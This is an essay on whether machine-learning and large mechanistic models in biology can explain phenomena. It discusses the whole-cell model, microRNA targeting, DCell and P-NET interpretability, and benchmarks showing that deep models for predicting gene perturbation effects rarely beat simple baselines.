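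If too many parts make a model unintelligible, they should do so whether a computer or a person put them there. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a computer model of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. They built it by hand from 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, using more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. Nobody could work out in their head how a change in one gene would affect the rest. By Ratti and López-Rubio's third step, this model is as unintelligible as anything PARADIGM produces, although it is mechanistic throughout.

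They could accept this, since their premise is about large models in general. But then the trade-off is between detail and intelligibility, and machine learning is only one way to get a very detailed model.

The whole-cell model did, however, help explain a pattern in its simulations. Cells varied a great deal in how long they took to start copying their DNA and in how long the copying took, but less in the total time. Karr and colleagues found the reason by looking at a few quantities during the runs. A cell that starts late has had longer to build up the molecules it makes DNA from, so it copies quickly until they run out. Readers can follow this explanation without thinking about the model's 525 genes, although the model was needed to find it.

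The model also helped researchers plan experiments. In 2013 Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues measured how fast real bacteria grew with single genes disrupted. Where the measured growth rate differed from the model's, they used the difference to predict new rates for particular enzymes, and then confirmed predictions by experiment. This looks like the kind of use that is supposed to make a model intelligible.

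### Does intelligibility depend on unaided memory?

Ratti and López-Rubio admit that simulations may let people handle more parts. They still hold that no one could anticipate how changing one step of a very large model would affect all the others, and that the model therefore remains unintelligible even if a simulation reproduces the phenomenon. But for a build-it test, an experimenter only needs to know what the change will do to the phenomenon, and perhaps to a few measurable intermediate steps.

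The Goodwin model of the circadian clock shows that even a small model can be a problem for their standard. It has only three variables, which anyone can hold in working memory, yet nobody can tell by picturing the loop whether it will keep oscillating. Even Goodwin got this wrong, and it took algebra to settle the question. If a model is intelligible only when a person can animate it mentally, then a model with three parts can be unintelligible. The standard could allow pencil and paper, but then it is hard to see why it should rule out a computer.

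Hegarty's own work supports the same conclusion, since it also covers how people get round the limits of working memory by writing down intermediate results and splitting a problem into smaller ones. People also use rules that save them from picturing the motion. Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, give the example that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn in the same direction. With this rule, we can tell which way the last of a hundred pulleys in a row will turn without thinking about the ninety-eight in between. Munoz Rubke and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can mislead in less intuitive systems, and a cell is one of these systems.

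López-Rubio and Ratti have a deeper reason for insisting on what people can grasp. They think explanations are products of someone's thinking, so an explanation that no one can put together does not exist. One can agree with this and still reject the limit, because a biologist using a simulator can also put an explanation together. Their view does rule out treating the bare output of a simulation as an explanation. If the whole-cell model had shown only that the total time varies less than its stages, Karr and colleagues would have had to explain that result too.

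### Is the evidence the real obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that a model can help people understand a phenomenon even if they cannot follow the model's inner workings, provided there is good evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan thinks the obstacle to understanding is a lack of such evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the opacity that philosophers have focused on.

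The first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins soon form separate clusters. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods without any institutional racism. Showing that they do so in a real city would require evidence about why people there move, which a record of every coin's moves would not provide.

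Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- A network called Deep Patient predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It was surprisingly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its designers suspect that this is because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test says little about the patient. The network apparently relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and link uncertainty is higher.
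- A third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. When shown five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and other habits that have nothing to do with hormones.

All three models are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why we learn more from some than from others. This argument is convincing, and the third case shows how little we may learn about causes from a highly accurate model. But the comparison cannot show that opacity does no harm, because opacity never varies. To show that, Sullivan would need to compare a transparent model with an opaque one that has equally good evidence behind it. Also, in the skin cancer case, the explanation of why an irregular mole is dangerous comes mostly from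 dermatology. Sullivan later gave opacity a larger role in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that when mistakes are more serious, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more insight into how it works. This surely applies to decisions about cancer treatment.

On Sullivan's view, PARADIGM should do fairly well because its links come from experiments. But those experiments used other cells, and a tumour may have lost or altered a link that holds in healthy tissue. A biologist therefore needs evidence about this kind of tumour, which a smaller network would not supply.

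In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan still credits learned models with too much. They are fitted to real observations, so unlike Schelling's checkerboard they already have a connection to their target. But scientists do not know which causal mechanism lies behind the dependencies a model has found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and classes learned models as phenomenological, meaning that they describe regularities but not what produces them. That description fits Deep Patient well. PARADIGM falls between phenomenological and mechanistic models, since it specifies the parts and whether one raises or lowers another, but not how.

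### Getting causes out of data

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman replies to the claim that machine learning rules out explanation. On a widely held view, explaining something means identifying its causes and saying what would have happened if they had been different. Some machine learning programs are designed to find causes, and Buijsman argues that these can provide explanations.

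Ordinary predictive models cannot be trusted to do so, as a hospital study by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows. Their program learned that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the records because the hospital sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better. The prediction was accurate for patients treated in the usual way, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The program's size did not cause this mistake, since a two-column table of asthma and deaths would have led to it as well.

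Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes with a method called double machine learning. Suppose that sicker patients get more of a drug. Each dose shortens a hospital stay by two days, and each point of severity lengthens it by five:

stay = −2 × dose + 5 × severity

dose = severity + other differences, such as doctors' habits

If severity and the other differences vary equally and independently, a researcher who compares only doses and stays will find that each dose seems to add half a day to the stay. The drug looks harmful because the sickest patients receive the most of it. In double machine learning, one program predicts the dose from severity and another predicts the stay from severity. The researcher subtracts each prediction from the actual value and compares the remainders. Each dose above the predicted number goes with a stay two days shorter than predicted, which is the correct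 effect. Learning programs are useful here because the real relations may involve many more variables and be far more complicated than these two equations.

The researcher must already know that severity affects both the dose and the stay, and must have measured severity. Such assumptions are expressed as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Programs can also try to learn the graph, but this is much less reliable. In one test that Buijsman describes, a program found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and pointed it the wrong way in 35. It also included one false arrow in 95 of 100 runs. With only two variables and no experiment, tests of statistical independence cannot show whether A causes B or B causes A.

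Buijsman is more cautious about models that researchers have trained only to predict. Researchers can try to extract a small causal model from a large network, but it will inherit the network's mistakes, such as the false protective effect of asthma. Buijsman therefore treats the result as a candidate explanation that experimenters still have to test. Ratti and López-Rubio give roughly the same status to any model before biologists have worked on it, which suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

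McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when a model draws on a large number of indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms would produce practically the same relationships in the data. Neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is then enough to show that a researcher has found the right mechanism. A coherent explanation can also be wrong in a small model. Neuberg's scheme for fermentation was short, coherent and easy to use in planning experiments, but its central intermediate was wrong.

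## MicroRNA and yeast: known parts built into a learned model

Many mechanisms can fit the same data, so some biologists build what they already know into a model before they train it. To model microRNAs, short molecules that reduce the output of genes, they wrote down the mechanism and used a neural network to estimate one quantity in it. To model yeast, they arranged a neural network's connections to match a catalogue of the cell's parts and processes, and trained it to predict growth.

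### A known mechanism with a missing quantity

A microRNA is a piece of RNA about 22 nucleotides (chemical letters) long. It works inside a protein called Argonaute, and together they attach to mRNAs that contain a matching sequence. The cell then breaks these mRNAs down faster and makes less protein from them. The match matters most at nucleotides 2 to 8 of the microRNA, called the seed. MicroRNAs target most human genes.

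Biologists knew all this but could not predict how strongly a given microRNA would repress a given gene. In *Predicting effective microRNA target sites in mammalian mRNAs*, Agarwal, Bell and colleagues (2015) predicted repression from features that tend to accompany strong repression, such as the type of match and the sequence around it. Their program, TargetScan7, did at least as well as competing methods but explained only 14% of the variation in how mRNA levels changed when researchers added a microRNA to cells.

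In *The biochemical basis of microRNA targeting efficacy* (2019), McGeary, Lin and colleagues started from the mechanism instead. If repression depends on how often Argonaute is bound to an mRNA, it should depend on how tightly Argonaute binds there. Until shortly before, researchers had measured binding strength for only a few sequences and three microRNAs. Chemists can calculate how tightly two free strands of RNA pair, but Argonaute changes how tightly they bind. In the new measurements, binding rose much less steeply with the calculated strength of pairing than it would for free strands. White worried about cases like this, in which a law that holds for isolated parts fails once the parts are in the mechanism.

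### From binding to repression

To measure binding, McGeary and colleagues mixed purified Argonaute, loaded with one microRNA, with a large excess of RNA molecules that each had 37 random positions. They passed the mixture through a filter that holds back protein and sequenced the RNA that stayed behind with it. A sequence much more common on the filter than in the original mixture must bind well. At the lowest concentration of Argonaute, the best site for a microRNA called miR-1 was 38 times as common on the filter as in the original mixture.

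That number is not a binding strength, because at higher concentrations the strongest sites fill up while weaker ones keep filling. The researchers therefore used five concentrations and, for each of six microRNAs, looked for the set of binding strengths that best explained all five results. When they searched for binding sites without assuming that the seed matters, the four strongest short sites for miR-1 were still the familiar seed matches. But each microRNA also had some imperfect sites of its own, and the two nucleotides on either side of a site could change its binding about a hundredfold.

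The model that connects binding with repression is short. Let *a* be the concentration of free Argonaute carrying the microRNA, and let K be the concentration at which it occupies a site half of the time, so a lower K means tighter binding. The average number of Argonaute complexes on an mRNA is then

N = a / (a + K₁) + a / (a + K₂) + …

with one term for each site. For sites in the part of the mRNA that codes for protein, the model multiplies K by 5.5, presumably because the machinery that reads the mRNA gets in the way. Each bound complex speeds up decay:

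decay rate = normal rate × (1 + 1.8N)

If the cell keeps making the mRNA at the same rate, the share that remains is 1 / (1 + 1.8N). McGeary and colleagues fitted the 5.5 and the 1.8 to data from cells. They also corrected for background binding, which the invented example below leaves out. The mRNA in this example has two sites in the tail (the stretch after the coding region) and one in the coding region.

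| | K | Occupancy when a = 1 | Occupancy when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong site in the tail | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Weak site in the tail | 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Strong site in the coding region | 1 × 5.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| N | | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| mRNA that remains | | 39% | 30% |

Doubling the microRNA does not double its effect, because the strong site is already half full. If a mutation destroys the strong site in the tail while a = 1, N falls to 0.35 and 61% of the mRNA remains. A biologist can check both predictions in the laboratory, so the model allows the kind of build-it test that Ratti and López-Rubio ask of an intelligible model.

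### A network for the binding strengths nobody has measured

Measuring every microRNA this way would take too long, so McGeary and colleagues trained a neural network to predict K from the first 10 nucleotides of a microRNA and any 12 nucleotides of a target. Its first layer processes single pairs of nucleotides, the next processes neighbouring pairs, and a third accounts for their positions. The training data included more than 1.5 million measured binding strengths from the six microRNAs and 68,112 measurements of mRNA levels from cells that had received one of 16 microRNAs. They fitted the network and the biochemical model together to match both the binding strengths and the mRNA levels as closely as possible.

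The table gives the share of variation in mRNA changes that each method explained. The extended model adds three features, including how well evolution has conserved a site.

| Test | TargetScan | Biochemical model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five microRNAs with measured binding | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| Twelve new microRNAs, with binding predicted by the network | 13% | 18% | 20% |

The improvement is smaller than a comparison with TargetScan's original 14% suggests. TargetScan reached 25% when McGeary and colleagues tested it on their cleaner data for the five microRNAs, and 28% when they retrained it on such data. No method could explain all of the variation, because some is experimental noise and some comes from repressed genes that affect other genes. After allowing for both, the researchers estimated that the extended model explains about 60% of the direct effects with measured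 binding strengths and about 50% with predicted ones.

They also tested whether the imperfect sites contributed to the model's predictions by giving each microRNA the imperfect sites of another, in all 309 possible ways. The predictions got worse, so the imperfect sites carry some information about the microRNA they belong to, although the ordinary seed matches matter far more.

### Gross's case against a forced choice

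McGeary and colleagues used machine learning and mechanistic modelling in one program. Much of the philosophical debate treats the two as alternatives, including the argument that prediction and explanation trade off. *Mechanistic models versus machine learning* (2018) raises the question of why anyone should study the mechanisms of a disease if a computer can predict its outcome directly. Gross replies in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology* that this is a false choice.

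Gross also argues that the network contributes to the explanation because it predicts a quantity, K, that has a definite causal role in the mechanism. If biologists had measured K in a test tube, they would accept the resulting account of repression as mechanistic, even though a measured value, like a predicted one, does not explain why two molecules bind as they do. Gross rejects the objection that a mechanism with an opaque network inside it is only a sketch, on the grounds that every field has a level at which its explanations stop. Biologists who study gene regulation do not have to explain particle physics, and most of them do not need to explain how each nucleotide contributes to binding either.

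This is a counterexample to the claim that machine learning must get in the way of mechanistic explanation. But a predicted K is less reliable than a measured one. Besides ordinary error, the computer adjusted both models together, so the network could shift its binding strengths to make up for a mistake elsewhere. Suppose a site is occupied half of the time and the correct figure for the effect on decay is 1.8, so decay is 1.9 times the normal rate. If the model used 1.2 instead, the network could still get the decay right by predicting an occupancy of 0.75. For the six microRNAs with measured binding, such a shift would worsen the fit to those measurements. But eleven of the microRNAs in the training data had only measurements from cells, which would not prevent the shift. The test on twelve new microRNAs also compared predictions with repression in cells, so it could miss the problem.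 Biochemists could settle the matter by measuring the binding of a few of those twelve.

Gross's most ambitious suggestion is that a network like this might count as a new kind of theory. A similar case is climate models in which a network replaces the equations for small processes such as cloud formation. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that such networks learn no physical principles and so fail at temperatures outside their training data. Gross thinks the microRNA case is safer because the number of possible pairings is finite, but ten nucleotides and twelve nucleotides can combine in about 18 trillion ways, and researchers had measured binding for only six of the roughly one million possible ten-nucleotide beginnings. The network did fairly well on microRNAs it had not been trained on, which is a better reason for confidence.

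The model may do less well in other animals. Vega-Badillo, Zamore and Jouravleva (2026), in *Biochemical principles of miRNA targeting in flies*, used the same binding method on five fly microRNAs. They found a narrower range of sites than in mammals and little tolerance for imperfect seed matches, so a network trained on mammalian data would probably overrate imperfect sites in flies. Gross allows that the theory may look different in different organisms. That seems fair for the binding strengths, but the occupancy equation should apply to flies with only the values of K changed, which makes it the more general part of the theory.

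Gross admits that one case cannot show where a whole field is heading, but thinks that many problems in molecular biology have a similar form. One example is protein folding, because biologists use the structures that the program AlphaFold predicts to work out mechanisms. But the approach depends on two things that biologists often lack: enough knowledge of the mechanism to say where K belongs in it, and an experiment that measures K separately from the effect they want to explain.

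### A network in the shape of a yeast cell

Hundreds of scientists compiled the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of cell components and processes. It also records which entries belong to which larger ones. UC San Diego's *Toward a New Model of the Cell* puts it at 34,765 terms and 64,635 relations between them, covering more than 80 species.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, used this hierarchy to set the connections in a neural network called DCell. It has 2,526 subsystems, each with its own group of 20 to 1,075 neurons. Each group takes input only from the genes and smaller subsystems within its subsystem, and sends output only to the larger subsystems that contain it. The network's input records which genes a yeast cell has lost, and a single neuron at the top gives the predicted growth. According to the Ideker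 Lab, which built DCell, the network was trained on about 12 million measurements of yeast strains, most of which lacked two genes.

A simplified, invented piece of such a network shows how a deletion travels upwards. Suppose that DNA repair has two component processes, A and B, and that each has the value 1 if a deletion has stopped it and 0 otherwise. One neuron stands for repair as a whole:

repair = tanh(2A + 2B − 3)

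The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. When processes A and B are both working, the value is about −1. With one stopped it is −0.76, and with both stopped it is +0.76. The next neuron up can then predict slow growth whenever the value is positive, which happens only if both processes have stopped.

This is the logical rule AND. Ma and colleagues found that some subsystems in the trained network followed rules of this type. This makes biological sense, because a cell can often cope with losing one of two repair processes but not both. DCell correctly predicted slow growth for yeast that had lost both REV7 and RAD57, two genes involved in DNA repair. The researchers also calculated how much each subsystem improved the prediction of growth. About a fifth of the subsystems (484) accounted for 80% of the total improvement.

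DCell predicted growth nearly as accurately as a laboratory measurement. *Hierarchical Models of Biological Systems*, a dissertation from the same university, reports that DCell did better than an earlier method that used the hierarchy without a neural network. That earlier method had already done much better than methods with no hierarchy, and had correctly predicted growth in new experiments on 2,503 pairs of deletions.

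DCell is equivalent to a fully connected network with most of its weights fixed at zero, so a fully connected network with the same neurons could reproduce anything DCell does. If the hierarchy helps, it does so by making training easier. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, but only 5,000 if each neuron in the second layer receives input from five in the first. Any equally sparse wiring would give the same reduction, whether or not it reflected biology. Testing whether the biology helps therefore requires comparing the real hierarchy with a scrambled one that has the same number of connections, rather than with a fully connected network.

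The developers tried rearranging the hierarchy. *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018) reports that the virtual cell "knows" when an arrangement is not biologically possible. European Scientist's *Machine learning paves way simulating human cell biology* says more plainly that the network could not make sound predictions from biologically senseless information. If scrambling the hierarchy harms the predictions, the way the Gene Ontology groups genes contains information about growth. This would support the Gene Ontology as a whole, but it would be weaker evidence about any single group of neurons.

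### Does a unit labelled "DNA repair" represent DNA repair?

The label has some basis because the neurons for DNA repair receive input only from genes that the Gene Ontology assigns to repair. Their state can change only if a deletion affects one of those genes, whereas any neuron in an ordinary network may respond to any gene.

But the training data contained only deletions and growth, not measurements of how well each strain repaired its DNA, so nothing in training pushed the neurons to track repair specifically. Many genes have several functions. If losing a repair gene also slows growth by disturbing the cell's metabolism, the repair neurons will help predict growth by responding to that too. Their state then summarises whatever effects the repair genes have on growth.

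The meaning of a high value is arbitrary. In the invented example, +0.76 stands for failed repair. Reversing the sign of every number inside the brackets changes this value to −0.76, but every prediction stays the same if the sign of the next neuron's weight on repair is also reversed. A researcher who reads a positive state as "repair is active" would be right about only one of these two networks, and no growth experiment could distinguish them.

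This is the main difference from the microRNA model, where K is also named after a quantity, but more than a million binding measurements keep it close to that quantity. DCell could be checked in a comparable way by measuring DNA damage in many strains and seeing whether the activity of the repair neurons tracks it, especially among strains that grow equally fast.

Researchers more often check whether the important units make sense to a biologist. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* warns that many studies present the rediscovery of known relations as evidence that a model is plausible, and that even untrained networks can produce meaningful-looking maps of important features. Agreement with known biology is particularly weak evidence for these models because that knowledge was used to set their connections.

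### Training the same network fifty times

*Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* lists ten successors to DCell that use variants of its design. One of the best known is P-NET, which has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways and uses genetic data from 1,013 patients to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread. After training, a further calculation scores each unit's importance, and researchers take the highest-scoring units as clues to what makes the cancer spread.

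Training begins from random weights, so the same network trained twice on the same data can end up different. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times. Its accuracy barely changed. Many importance scores stayed about the same, but a significant number did not, and in two of the six layers the top unit of the published network came second in the retrained ones. The scores varied much more in DTox, a similar network. Correlations between its scores in different runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so in some pairs of runs the scores were almost exactly reversed.

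This can happen whenever the data contain the same information twice. Suppose that two genes, one in pathway P and one in pathway Q, are always mutated together. A network that predicts the outcome from 0.9P + 0.1Q is then as accurate as one that uses 0.1P + 0.9Q, but a researcher would call P the important pathway in one case and Q in the other. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging over many runs. Of the 25 models they reviewed, only one came from a study that had trained it repeatedly.

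Averaging does not remove errors that every run shares. Some genes and pathways have far more connections than others, so more information reaches their units whatever the data contain. To measure this effect, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly, so no gene was more informative than any other. Some units still consistently got much higher scores. They then assigned the patients' outcomes at random, which left nothing real to learn. The network's predictions on new patients were no better than guessing, but its importance scores were again similar from run to run and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real data.

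So a stable interpretation can come entirely from how the network's units are connected. P-NET already adjusted each unit's score for its number of direct connections, but this was not enough because the scores depended more on how many other units could reach that unit by any path.

To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the scores obtained on shuffled data from those obtained on real data. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is well known to matter in prostate cancer, kept a high score, while TP53, the gene for p53, fell below zero. They then trained the network separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction, as if the same genes mattered almost equally in all four, and from −0.02 to 0.47 afterward.

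The corrected scores are clearly more specific to each cancer, but this does not make them correct. A gene may have many recorded connections because biologists have studied it heavily, and they may have studied it heavily because it is important. In that case, subtracting the effect of the network's wiring also removes some of the gene's real effect. TP53's negative score means that P-NET provides no evidence for the gene beyond what its position in the network would produce. It does not show that p53 is irrelevant.

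### What a fixed hierarchy leaves out

Training can strengthen or weaken DCell's connections, but it cannot add a subsystem or connection that the Gene Ontology lacks. The weights of missing connections stay at zero. UC San Diego reports that Trey Ideker, whose laboratory built DCell, has called the Gene Ontology "incomplete and hard to update based on new data".

Suppose someone in 1914 had built a network that followed Neuberg and Kerb's scheme for fermentation. It would have had a unit for methylglyoxal between sugar and alcohol, but no unit for hexosediphosphate. All of sugar's contribution to the prediction would have passed through the methylglyoxal unit, so that unit would have looked important on almost any data. Good predictions would have seemed to confirm methylglyoxal's role. Poor predictions might have shown that something was wrong with the scheme, but no one could have learned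 from the network that hexosediphosphate was missing.

Modellers also remove parts for practical reasons. *Discovering the mechanism of action of drugs with a sparse explainable network* describes SparseGO, a relative of DCell that predicts how cells respond to drugs. In one version, its designers kept a term only if it had at least five genes and, if it had component terms, at least ten genes that differed from theirs. They deleted the other terms and moved their genes up to a larger term. This keeps the network manageable, but a process that depends on only four genes can then never show up as important in the model, however strongly it affects the response.

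Modellers can relax the wiring instead of fixing it. *Deep GONet* introduces the Gene Ontology through a penalty during training, so departures from the hierarchy are costly but possible. To see how a penalty of this general kind works, take a single connection that the catalogue lacks. Suppose that its best weight according to the data is 2, and that the program minimises

(w − 2)² + cw²

where w is the weight and c sets how heavily the program penalises it. The minimum is at w = 2 / (1 + c). With c = 1 the connection gets a weight of 1, so a researcher would notice it, while with c = 99 it gets only 0.02. A small penalty therefore lets the data propose a missing link, but it also lets in more links that merely fit the noise.

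Another option is to derive the hierarchy from data before training begins. Ma and colleagues also built a version of DCell on a hierarchy that a program called CliXO had computed from similarities between genes. Some of its groups matched no documented process, but the trained network relied on several of these to predict growth, which is evidence for them. The method can therefore suggest undocumented parts, but it identifies each one only as an unnamed list of genes. Biologists still have to find out in the laboratory what those genes do together.

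## Predicting the effect of switching off a gene: how much theory a data-driven model still uses

Some biologists want to use far less prior knowledge than DCell does. They train large general-purpose networks on the gene activity of millions of cells, usually without specifying which genes belong together. They then use the network to predict how switching off a gene will affect a cell. If the predictions were reliable, biologists could screen thousands of genes on a computer and test only the promising ones in the laboratory.

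### The data and the task

A cell copies its active genes into mRNA, so the amount of mRNA from a gene is a rough measure of its activity. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these molecules separately for each cell. The result is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene, often tens of thousands of columns. The counts are noisy because the method misses many molecules. Public databases contain data from over 100 million cells, according to *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026).

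Most of these cells come from observation alone. To see what a gene does, researchers use Perturb-seq, which *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes as a pooled screen combined with single-cell sequencing. They give a mixed population of cells many different guide molecules, each aimed at one gene, then sequence every cell to find out which guide it received and how its mRNA changed. In the version called CRISPR interference, the guide leads a disabled form of the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 to the start of a gene, where an attached repressor stops the cell from copying the gene into mRNA. Another version makes genes more active.

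A foundation model is a large network first trained on a general task and then adapted to particular ones. Researchers train models such as scGPT and scFoundation to fill in gene activities hidden from the model, then continue the training on perturbed cells. The adapted model takes the profile of an unperturbed cell and the name of the gene to perturb, and predicts the activity of each of thousands of genes, but it does not return a pathway or a list of causes.

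### A baseline that only adds

Predicting the effect of changing two genes at once is a good test, because there is an obvious simple guess: each gene has the same effect as it has alone. If y is the measured activity of all genes on a logarithmic scale, the guess is

prediction for A and B together = y(A alone) + y(B alone) − y(control)

Here is an invented example with three read-out genes. One unit on this scale means a doubling of mRNA.

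| Read-out gene | Control | A raised | B raised | Additive prediction | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

A common measure of error is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the additive prediction it is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 1.0²), or about 1.01. Predicting no change from the control gives 2.24.

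Another measure, Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes. It is 0.97 for the additive prediction and would still be 0.97 if every predicted change were doubled, although the L2 distance would rise to 4.0. Pearson delta therefore measures how well the prediction matches the pattern of changes, regardless of their overall size.

A and B together raise gene 3 by 1.5 units, whereas their separate effects add up to 2.5. Geneticists call such a departure an interaction. It is buffering when the joint effect falls short of the sum, as here, and synergistic when it exceeds the sum. The additive baseline can never predict either kind because it treats the two genes as fully separable. A learned model therefore has to predict better than this baseline to show that it has learned anything about how genes work together.

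### The 2025 comparison

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step to convert their output into gene activities.

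The test on double perturbations used data from other researchers, who had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line from a leukaemia patient. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The test used five random splits of the pairs and measured error as the L2 distance over the 1,000 most active genes. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used none of the pairs.

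The full data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair of perturbed genes and a read-out gene. Here too, none of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline can find interactions because it in effect predicts buffering wherever the separate effects are large, and buffering was much more common than synergy. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

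A harder task is to predict the effect of a gene that nobody has perturbed in the training data. GEARS does this with the help of the Gene Ontology, the catalogue behind DCell, while the foundation models are supposed to have learned how genes are related during pretraining. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders used three more datasets, from K562 cells and a line of retinal cells called RPE1. One baseline simply predicted the average of all the training perturbations. Another was a linear model:

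Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the activity of every read-out gene under every perturbation, and b holds each gene's average activity. G describes each read-out gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, and W determines how the two combine. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

The same linear model consistently beat every other method when P was taken from perturbation experiments in the other cell line. Using what scGPT or scFoundation had learned about genes from unperturbed cells helped only a little, so the kind of data mattered more than the size of the network.

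The developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had reported better results, perhaps partly because some of their comparisons were easy. For example, the linear model in scGPT's own tests seems to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen. Other groups reached conclusions similar to those of the 2025 comparison. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat deep learning with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, plain averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

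### Is the measure at fault?

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a rebuttal from October 2025, attributes the models' poor results largely to how they were scored. A metric is well calibrated if it clearly separates a prediction known to be good from an uninformative one, and common metrics often fail this test.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and every measurement has a random error with variance 0.01. Predicting no change gives an expected squared error of 20, with 10 from the changed genes and 10 from noise. Repeating the experiment and using the second result as the prediction captures all 10 changes, but both measurements are noisy, so the expected squared error is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which is no better than predicting no change.

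If we count only the ten changed genes, the repeat has an error of 0.2 and the no-change prediction 10.1. This is a much better test of whether a model finds the effect, but a model that predicted the same change in all 1,000 genes would look nearly perfect. In workshop slides, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2025) note that noise dominates the signal when all genes are used, but that using only the most changed genes leaves out every negative example.

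In the rebuttal, which used better-calibrated measures and 14 datasets, deep models beat the average, control and linear baselines. This corrects the 2025 result, but the deep models beat the additive baseline only in some cases. The additive baseline had also come out ahead in the earlier comparison when only the most changed genes were counted for double perturbations, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain the earlier result.

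### Two public competitions

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run a Virtual Cell Challenge every year since 2025. In the first one, teams received data on 150 switched-off genes in human embryonic stem cells, and the final test was on 100 other genes in the same cells. Roohani, Dobin and colleagues, in *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, define the three scores. One is the share of the truly changed genes that the model identifies. Another is the average error over all genes. The third, called perturbation discrimination, checks whether the prediction for a gene is closer to the true result for that gene than to the results for others:

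score = 1 − (rank − 1) / N

With N = 100 perturbations, a prediction closest to its own true result scores 1, and random guessing averages about 0.5.

Teams soon found that they could raise this score by scaling up their predicted changes. Suppose perturbation A changes two read-out genes by (1, 1), perturbation B changes them by (0.1, −0.1), and a model predicts (0.2, 0.2) for A. Adding up the absolute differences, the prediction is 1.6 away from A and 0.4 away from B, so it matches B instead of A. Multiplied by ten, the prediction becomes (2, 2), which is 2 away from A and 4 away from B. It now matches A, although its average error per gene has risen from 0.8 to 1.0. gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some transformations of random data scored higher than the top models.

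Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures. Almost all did worse than the baseline on average error. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a simple model from 1970 led for a while and finished 15th of more than 300 final entries.

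The 2026 task was harder and closer to what biologists need, since many kinds of human cell are difficult to perturb. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), there was no training set. Teams saw six cell lines only in their unperturbed state and had to predict the effect of switching off each listed gene. Three of the lines were reserved for the final test. Six scoring measures replaced the previous three so that exaggerated predictions would gain less.

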